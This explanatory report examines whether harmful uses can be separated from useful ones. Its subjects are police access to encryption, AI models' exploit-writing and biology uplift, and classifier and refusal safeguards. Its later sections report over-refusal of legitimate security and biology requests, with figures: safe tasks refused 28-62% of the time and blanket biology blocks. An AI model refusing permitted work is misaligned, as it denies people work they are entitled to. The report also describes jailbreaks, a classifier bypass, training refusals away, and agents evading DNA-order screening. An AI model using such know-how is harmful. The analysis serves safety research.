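The police would get a key to new messages in one conversation, but not to earlier ones. However, an abuser would only need to control the provider's server, which they could do by hacking it, bribing an employee or ordering the company to help. Adding a listener to a million chats would mean changing a million database entries, which is much easier than seizing a million phones. The law and the company's own rules would therefore have to limit access, which Savage's design does by requiring physical possession of the phone.

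Some apps let Ana and Ben compare codes to check that nobody has added another key. To keep the listener secret, the provider would have to make that check unreliable. It would need to build this ability into everyone's app because it can't know in advance who will become a suspect. The *Coalition Letter to GCHQ on Ghost Proposal* (2019) argued that the plan would undermine the systems that confirm who is in a conversation and could introduce accidental flaws. Innocent users would still have a strong cipher, but they could no longer trust the app to show who had the key.

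### Scanning on the user's device

Client-side scanning checks content on the phone before the app encrypts it. The simplest version looks for known images of child sexual abuse. Software reduces each photo to a fingerprint, a number that stays the same or nearly the same when someone resizes the picture. It then compares the fingerprint with those of known images. The software reports any match; otherwise, little or nothing leaves the phone. Apple announced a system of this kind in 2021 for photos on their way to iCloud, and later abandoned it.

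Matching photos against a list of known child abuse images separates harm from benefit very well in theory, because nobody reads the messages of people who send no listed images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, says that this matching is effective, protects privacy and is already in use. But if people sent 10 billion photos a day and the software wrongly matched one in a million, it would flag 10,000 innocent photos daily. Apple planned to require several matches before anyone reviewed an account, which would greatly reduce the problem. Finding new images or adults grooming children is harder, because the software must interpret the content of pictures and conversations.

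*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argues that client-side scanning can fail, that offenders can evade it and that governments can abuse it. An offender might alter an image until its fingerprint changes, or use an app that doesn't scan. A fingerprint is just a number, so users can't tell whether one on the software's list represents a photo of a crime or a cartoon of a president. A government that controlled the list could search every phone for the cartoon without changing the software. Honest management and outside audits of the list would reduce that danger, but users would have to trust both. The paper also argues that scanning everyone's devices is bulk interception in practice, even if the software reports very few people.

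### What the European Union is negotiating

The European Union has debated scanning messages since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". The proposal covered encrypted messages. An interim regulation lets providers scan content voluntarily until April 3, 2028, but expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), an account by the anoni.net community, reports that negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content from the permanent rules as well.

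That exclusion became less certain on December 1, 2026, when the French outlet Contexte published a leaked text. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the Irish presidency of the Council, which represents the member governments, proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. The change would permit companies to scan encrypted apps on users' devices but would not require them to.

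The other main dispute is about whose messages providers may scan. According to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), the Council wants voluntary scanning of all users, while the Parliament wants compulsory scanning of suspects, with a judge's approval. At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Alexandersson (2026), in *Chat Control 2*, reports that the Council presidency had no mandate to accept the Parliament's model for private messages, partly because some governments oppose orders against specific users and others oppose orders that lead to indiscriminate scanning.

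Ambassadors of the member states met on December 2, and the negotiators hoped to finish on December 8, though Reuter thought a deal was far from certain. O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government children's safety was at risk unless the two sides agreed "without delay". Breyer (2026), a longtime campaigner against the law, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

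PC Format's *Unia Europejska* (2025) reports that ProtectEU, the internal security strategy the European Commission presented in April 2025, includes developing ways for police to gain lawful access to encrypted data.

### EncroChat, ANOM and lawful hacking

The police operation against EncroChat seems to show that access can be limited to criminals. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging to about 60,000 people, many of them in organised crime. In 2020 French police used the company's servers to install malware on the phones. The malware copied messages from the phones, so the police didn't need to break the encryption. By June 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted more than 6,500 arrests from the operation.

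The FBI secretly ran a phone network called ANOM with help from the Australian police. Criminals recommended the phones to one another and bought about 12,000 of them. The app attached a key to each message, which let the investigators decrypt a copy. By the time they revealed the operation in June 2021, they had collected 27 million messages, and police had made more than 800 arrests.

ANOM was exceptional access of the kind that *Keys Under Doormats* warned about, with investigators able to read every message. It did little harm to the public because few honest people had any reason to buy the phones. That depended on who the customers were, and would no longer be true if a government did the same to WhatsApp, whose billions of users are mostly not criminals. Police also find this kind of access hard to keep. EncroChat discovered the malware within months and told its customers to throw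 their phones away, and anyone who switched to an ordinary messaging app was using the same service as the general public.

Police can also hack one suspect's phone, using a flaw that is already in its software. They can then read messages after the phone decrypts them, which leaves the cipher intact. In a 2014 article, Bellovin, Blaze, Clark and Landau recommended regulated hacking over mandatory access. They argued that software will always have flaws, so using existing ones is better than deliberately adding new ones for everybody. They also thought hacking a whole population would be much harder than hacking a few suspects.

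Police hacking is probably the strongest counterexample to the claim that police can't get access to encrypted data without weakening it for others, but bystanders still bear some of the risk. Police who want a hacking tool to keep working have a reason not to tell the manufacturer about the flaw it uses, and criminals may find the same flaw before it is fixed. A 2014 article therefore recommended that police generally report flaws. The tools can also leak. In 2017 someone took 900 gigabytes of data from Cellebrite, a company that sells phone-unlocking tools to police, and extortionists later claimed to have source code from its competitor Grayshift. More than 2,000 American agencies have acquired such tools.

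Monteiro uses these risks to question whether rejecting built-in access always makes people safer. If police stopped buying hacking tools and used a design like Savage's, the market for secret flaws might shrink and manufacturers might fix more of them. The gain could exceed the added risk from built-in access. This is a thought experiment, and Monteiro does not estimate either effect, but it means that anyone judging the security of such designs has to compare them with what police do now.

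### Is safe access impossible?

Nobody has proved that safe police access is impossible. Bellovin and colleagues wrote that a safe system based on CLEAR was possible, "though to us, not plausible". Green, quoted in Boing Boing (2018), says that cryptographers love attempting crazy problems but have thought about key escrow on a massive scale and don't think it will work. Researchers on both sides, including Savage, agree that no current design is ready for billions of phones.

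Logic alone rules out perfect access, because police can't recover a key that no longer exists, a thief might steal a key that is kept, and users can add their own encryption. A government might still accept imperfect access that caught careless offenders and rarely harmed anyone else. Whether such access is possible depends on how well companies guard keys, how quickly computing gets cheaper, and which governments can make requests.

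The case against police access is well supported for messages, because the designs either leave lasting keys that can be stolen, let in anyone with enough money, or depend on the honesty of whoever controls a server or a list. The case is weaker for seized phones. Savage's proposal makes mass surveillance impractical by requiring a delay and physical possession of the phone, and much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a few large companies can protect a key that they use often. The claim that encryption's harms can't be separated from its benefits is therefore a judgement about cost, scale and trust, and better engineering could change it.

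In *Podchasov v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that governments could not require providers to keep the ability to decrypt messages, largely because this would weaken security for all users. One legal commentator thinks the ruling might still allow a technology without that effect. Monteiro argues that privacy would still be at stake, because even a perfectly secure system would build a means of surveillance into the devices of people who are not suspected of anything.

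## How far dangerous and useful skills overlap in AI models

Engineers who want to give police safe access to encrypted data have to add something to the system, because a cipher has no harmful part to remove. An AI model has many skills, and a developer might be able to leave out the dangerous ones. That would work only if the dangerous skills are distinct from the useful ones. If breaking into computers, for example, is just good programming and reasoning applied to a badly written program, a developer can't remove that skill without making the model a worse programmer.

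### From a flaw to a patch or a break-in

In early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system that runs mainly on servers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the flaw in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. FreeBSD's file-sharing software set aside 96 bytes of memory for part of each incoming message but accepted up to 400 bytes, so a long message could overwrite up to 304 bytes of adjacent memory.

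Finding the flaw means noticing the mismatch between 96 and 400. A tester can demonstrate it by sending a message that is too long and showing that the program misbehaves, and a programmer can patch it by adding a line that rejects such messages. Exploiting it is harder, because the attacker must choose the extra bytes so that the computer carries out the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit, with no human help after the first request, that gave a stranger on the internet complete control of the server.

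| Step | Why a defender does it | Why an attacker does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | To learn what needs fixing | To find a way in |
| Demonstrate it | To convince the maintainers and test the fix | To confirm that the flaw is real |
| Write a patch | To close the flaw | No reason, but a published patch shows where the flaw was |
| Write an exploit | To judge how urgent the fix is | To take control |
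| Attack a live network | To test it with the owner's permission | To steal data or do damage |

Attackers and defenders do the same work in the first two steps. Patching can also help attackers, because they can study a patch to learn what it fixed, and many computers go without it for months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux operating system. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for them succeeded.

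Writing exploits helps defenders as well as attackers, because defenders use them to decide which flaws to fix first. Anthropic's researchers say they might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw after reading the code, because a standard protection normally stops this kind of attack. The working exploit showed that the protection was missing from that part of the program.

### What Anthropic measured in Mythos Preview

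Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, largely because of its skill at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues had tested it on about a thousand open-source projects, running it once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, where a program takes in outside data. They graded the worst crash it could cause at each one from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next).

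Two earlier Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 (the two lowest), one at tier 3 and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs. In a separate test on Firefox, Mythos Preview turned known flaws into working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

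Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to write exploits. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model much better at patching. Their account is the most direct evidence that exploit-writing is not a distinct skill, but it is not an experiment. The model was presumably trained on many public accounts of old exploits, and a fair test would compare it with a model that programs equally well but was not trained on them.

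The record of Opus 4.6 suggests that a model can, for a while, be much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which is how Anthropic described it in March 2026. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, shows the same gap. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and earns credit for each of 16 steps towards a full exploit. The highest step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of them, and no other model achieved it on any with the standard set-up.

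For a few months, the best models helped defenders a lot with finding bugs but gave attackers little help with exploits. Nobody designed this gap. It existed because an exploit takes many steps and one mistake can ruin the result, and it closed when models became reliable enough to complete all the steps. A developer who held back general progress to preserve the gap would also have given up the several hundred extra crashes that Mythos Preview found.

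### Kimi K3, a good general model with weak exploits

Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's open-weight model, looks like an example of a model that does well on general tests without being good at writing exploits. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it jointly in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives its ExploitBench score as 32%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. The agencies had switched off the US models' external safeguards so that the test compared ability.

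The second test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. Its 32 steps ran from reconnaissance through stolen passwords to data theft, according to TechInformed. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its own safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, and the agencies gave the model its initial access, so this result is weak evidence of the risk to well-guarded companies. It does show that a model that is weak at writing exploits can be dangerous to badly guarded ones.

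The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's uneven abilities may come from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a collection of Fable's answers would contain plenty of good programming and very few exploits. If Moonshot trained on such a collection, Kimi K3's uneven abilities would suggest that a model can learn much of a stronger model's general skill without its ability to write exploits.

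A simpler explanation is that Kimi K3 was a few months behind the best closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two earlier open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months before them. Four to seven months before Kimi K3's release, between December 2025 and March 2026, the best model was Opus 4.6 or something similar. Those models could not achieve arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench either. From the lag alone, we would therefore expect Kimi K3 to score zero, whether or not its data was filtered.

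Two other facts favour this explanation. In late 2025, CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found only modest progress over an older Chinese model, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Fable did not yet exist, and cyber filters would not explain weak mathematics. Then in October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the same base and much more general training. It wrote exploits well enough that the company deliberately curbed that skill, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

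The joint assessment tested only attack skills, so it can't show whether they can be separated from defensive ones. A model that found and patched flaws as well as the leading models but couldn't exploit them would be evidence that they can. If Kimi K3 also trails the leaders at finding and patching flaws, it is weaker at both kinds of security work. Its exploit score is also uncertain, because the agencies called their results preliminary and AISI thinks its usual methods slightly underestimate open-weight models.

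### Why weapons biology may be more distinct

A model writing an exploit already has most of what it needs. The flaw is in the program's code, and the model can try an attack and learn within seconds whether it worked. It can make up for knowledge it lacks by reasoning and making repeated attempts.

A model can work out less by reasoning in biology than in programming. Nobody can predict from general principles exactly how well a particular virus will grow in a particular type of cell. Someone has to measure it, and the result may appear in only a few papers. A model that had never seen those papers would have a gap that better reasoning could not easily fill, and filling it by experiment would take weeks in a laboratory. Removing such knowledge should also reduce a model's usefulness less, because almost every programmer wants a model that reasons well about code, but most biologists, doctors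 and students never need to know how to produce a dangerous virus.

Mythos Preview allows a rough check on this argument, because its general improvements could have raised its scores in both cybersecurity and biology. Its gains were much larger in cybersecurity. It produced 181 Firefox exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's virology tests, it scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long design tasks, compared with 0.79 and 0.91 for Opus 4.6, and 0.57 on a set of difficult questions, up from 0.48. The check is rough because Opus 4.6 was already near the top of the scale on one of the design tasks and near the bottom on exploits.

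### Where medicine and weapons use the same methods

The argument applies to rare facts about dangerous agents, but much of the work of making a biological weapon does not depend on such facts. One example is reverse genetics, the method of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Flu vaccine makers use it to create the weakened strains they grow, and gene therapy researchers use related methods to produce harmless viruses that carry genes into a patient's cells. Anyone doing this work, whatever their purpose, has to keep cells alive, join pieces of DNA and get the cells to produce virus.

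Designing new genetic sequences is another shared skill. Anthropic tests it with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that develops gene therapies. In one task, the model must predict which changes to the shell of a harmless virus will still allow it to assemble. Anthropic also describes sequence design as a starting point for many threats, including enhanced pathogens and new toxins.

Tests of both useful and dangerous skills show little sign of a gap between the two. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three tasks. Two of them, programming a laboratory robot and designing DNA fragments that fit together, are everyday research. The third, evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, is mainly useful to someone who wants to hide what they are ordering. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks.

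It can also be hard to tell users with harmful aims from those with legitimate ones, because a working scientist's request is likely to look like science whatever its purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*).

### How much models help people in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of uplift, which used a harmless gene-delivery virus as a stand-in for a dangerous one. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped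 laboratory, without instruction, to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. The models ran without safety classifiers.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

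The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people finished. The researchers planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Many commentators took the result to mean that the main obstacle was hands-on skill, which text can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this against the participants' notebooks and chat records in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In the DNA task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. Many of the 56 had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had tried a combination and method that could work,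 so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%) instead of 12 in 56 (21%). Models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

Some hands-on skills are also easier to learn than is commonly thought. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) estimates that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience.

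Models help much more when the work stays on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and design problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices probably did not get the best results the models could produce.

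Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview lies between these two, since participants had to produce a complete laboratory procedure but did not have to carry it out. Biologists with PhD-level training and no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and ten who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody wrote a complete procedure. Newer models still make this kind of mistake in ordinary biology. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning DNA assembly, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 30.6% and notes that the model's failed plans usually look convincing to anyone but a specialist.

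All these studies compare AI with the internet or with older models. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to compare it instead with models people can already download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind by Reflection, which developed the Beam model. The trial tested whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3 in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. It was too small for statistically significant results and involved no laboratory work.

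Hong and colleagues could use a harmless virus because the basic methods are the same for a dangerous one. Their figure of 1.4 therefore estimates how much AI helps both a student learning virology and a would-be attacker. A safeguard that lowered this figure for all users would reduce the help each receives.

### Which skills look more separable

Detailed knowledge of how to produce particular dangerous agents seems easiest to separate from useful skills. Few legitimate users need it, and a model can't easily infer it from the rest of biology. General laboratory advice and sequence design are much harder to separate, because medical researchers use them constantly.

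In cybersecurity, the harmful and useful sides of finding flaws are nearly inseparable, because attackers and defenders do the same work and get the same results. Writing exploits is easier to separate in principle, because most programmers never ask for it. But it seems to draw on the same reasoning as ordinary coding, so a model without this skill might regain it as its general skills improve. Whether an attack on a live network is a crime or a security test depends on the owner's permission, which can't be determined from the model's knowledge.

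Biology's advantage may shrink as models improve. In September 2026 Anthropic reported an exercise in which teams of biologists worked with its newer model, Mythos 5.1. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three included general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic warned that its automated tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make all biological research more productive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Leaving specialist knowledge out of a model would therefore hinder novices most, while trained biologists could supply some of the missing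 facts and still use the model's general skills.

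## Separating harmful from useful requests with refusals and classifiers

Developers of hosted models mostly leave dangerous skills in the model and try to control when people can use them. Refusal training makes the model decline some requests, while classifiers outside the model check the traffic. Anthropic uses both on Claude Fable 5 and has published enough detail to show roughly what they stop and how much they hinder honest users.

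### Why a model that refuses keeps its abilities

A language model writes an answer one word, or part of a word, at a time, choosing among likely continuations. Suppose someone asks for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. To use invented numbers, a model that has finished only the first stage of training might begin its answer with code 60% of the time and with an apology 1% of the time. In refusal training, the developer shows the model many such requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until an apology becomes much more likely than code. Developers also include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen program, so that the model learns to answer them.

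Refusal training changes how the model responds to requests that it recognises as harmful. It doesn't remove the knowledge of encryption and file systems that ransomware requires, and the developer wouldn't want to remove it, because honest programmers use the same knowledge. The model can still help with ransomware if someone uses a jailbreak, an unusual way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. People who download a model's weights don't need a jailbreak, because they can train the refusals away.

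Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later versions Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives some idea of what refusal training achieves without strict classifiers. Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, refused malicious programming tasks about as often as other recent Claude models and still helped with legitimate security work. But it was somewhat more likely than Anthropic's Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify.

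### Four categories and a safety margin

A classifier is usually a smaller model that reads the conversation and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. The developer picks a cut-off and blocks requests that score above it. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.98 to an open request for ransomware, 0.40 to a disguised one, 0.35 to a student's question about a famous old computer virus and 0.01 to a question about spreadsheets. With a cut-off of 0.5, the disguised request gets through. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 blocks it, but also blocks the student's question.

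Fable 5's check has two stages, according to SC Media. The first looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activations, the numbers its calculating units produce as it works. The second uses a classifier. Anthropic trained its new classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges about cyberattacks and on attacks that its own automated testers generated.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. One includes penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

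| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
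| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, log analysis, incident response, studying malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row the "safety margin". It sets the cut-off low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that was probably safe anyway. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

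Blocking the work in the second row knowingly shuts out some legitimate users. Penetration testers do this work every day, and Anthropic acknowledges that only the person's identity and authorisation distinguish it from a crime. Defenders also routinely use some of the prohibited techniques, such as copying data out of a client's network to show that a thief could. Anthropic prohibits these techniques because they help attackers far more than defenders.

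The line between the second and third rows depends on uplift, so it moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but today it would give an attacker nothing because every security scanner detects the flaw.

### Handing requests to a weaker model

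When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system usually notifies the user and sends the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. At launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8. The public could already use Opus 4.8, so an attacker whose request is sent there gets nothing that was not available before Fable 5's release. If the classifier flags a harmless request by mistake, the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers.

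Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If every one of those was a false alarm, and an answer from Opus 4.8 is worth 80% as much as one from Fable 5, the average loss is 5% of 20%, or 1%, which gives a u of 0.99. But the loss is uneven. An accountant may never see a block, while a penetration tester may find Fable 5 no better than Opus 4.8 for most of the working day.

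Biologists fared worst, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why Anthropic found it hard to separate harmful requests from useful ones. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning a weapon can present the work as this kind of research.

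In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should block and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through questions about health and education. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Rare facts about dangerous agents may be easier to separate from useful biology than exploit-writing is from programming, but a classifier that blocks whole fields of research does not make that separation.

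Comparing Fable with Mythos shows more directly how much safeguards hinder legitimate work, because the two models have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. The software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The cyber safeguards caused the gap, although the tasks were unrelated to cyberattacks.

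Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking when the company set flagged requests to fail instead of going to Opus 4.8. That puts s close to 1 against attackers who don't try to evade the classifiers. Testers in a public bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. So c is high for a universal jailbreak, but nobody knows how high. Anthropic learned within days that c is much lower for narrow jailbreaks.

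### The export-control order of June 2026

On the afternoon of June 12, 2026, Anthropic received the order that led it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government heard about the bypass that Amazon researchers found. Anthropic said the government's letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

In its reply, Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied, arguing that every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps, so if one gap justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

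Anthropic was defending its own product, and most of the evidence for its account comes from its own tests. But government testers at CAISI also examined the safeguards before and after the fix and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

The government had some reason for concern. Outsiders found a gap within three days of release, which suggests that there may be wider ones, and officials could not be sure that nobody would find them. But the order also took the model away from people who protect computers. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it deprived defenders of a tool while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, took the model's place.

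Anthropic trained a classifier to block the Amazon technique but did not publish how many more false alarms it caused. If weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic found, the classifier removed almost no uplift and made the model less useful. Its main benefit may have been helping to end the suspension.

Part of the trouble was that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors, so the Amazon bypass would probably score 0. A government might reasonably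 want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Opus 5. Anthropic also decided to let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. The number of blocks can therefore fall either because the classifier makes fewer mistakes or because Anthropic permits more.

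Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the two models on November 9. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The classifiers still block requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and the newer Opus 5 answers the biology ones.

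Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If so, the company has raised u without lowering s, and better engineering can still improve this kind of separation. But the size of the fall in blocks doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 requests, of which 20 were dangerous. Fable 5.2 would block about 450. If it still caught all 20, false alarms would fall from 980 to 430, but they would still make up 96% of blocks.

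There has been no obvious wave of cyberattacks on the public since Fable 5 came out. Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* that polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced one. This is weak evidence about the safeguards, because a poll of the general public could miss a small rise or attacks aimed at companies.

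### CyberDualEval: can models tell safe requests from unsafe ones?

The number of requests a provider blocks doesn't show whether it blocks the right ones. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this for seven closed models and three open-weight ones, including two of Anthropic's Opus models and five of OpenAI's GPT models. It did not test Fable.

The benchmark by Saebo and colleagues has 430 tasks, each built on a known flaw in real software or on a problem from a hacking competition. Every task has three phases, which the models attempt separately, making 1,290 requests in all. The model has to find and explain the flaw in the analysis phase, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real) in the second, and write an exploit in the third. Saebo and colleagues count every analysis as safe and every exploit as unsafe.

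A request for a proof of concept can be harmful or useful, so three security experts scored each request by how close a correct answer would bring someone to a working attack.

| Score | What a correct answer provides |
|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw exists and that an attacker can reach it |
| 2 | A limited effect under the attacker's control, such as overwriting a small area of memory |
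| 3 | A powerful and reusable tool, such as the ability to write to any memory address |
| 4 | The attack itself, or something that needs only trivial changes |

To check that the scores are meaningful, Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models working proofs of concept and asked for exploits. Level 4 proofs raised a DeepSeek model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks, and level 3 proofs raised them from 14 to 17 out of 24. The main analysis treats levels 1 and 2 as safe and levels 3 and 4 as unsafe, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 unsafe ones. Even specialists find this line hard to draw. Pairs of experts put a proof of concept on the same side of it 82% of the time.

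Five of the seven closed models refused all 703 unsafe requests, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Suppose a security firm sends 1,000 similar requests, of which 990 are safe and 10 are unsafe. Each of the five models would refuse all 10 unsafe requests and between 277 and 614 safe ones, or about 28 to 61 safe requests for each unsafe one. These rates apply to security work and would greatly overstate refusals in ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with hacking.

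Those five models refused every proof-of-concept request, including 157 safe ones and 273 unsafe ones. They differed on analysis, the most clearly defensive phase. GPT-6 Astra refused only 5 of the 430 analysis requests, while Opus 5.5's overall refusal rate implies that it refused about 209, nearly half. The older Opus 4.8 refused safe proof-of-concept requests more often than unsafe ones, at 93% and 76%.

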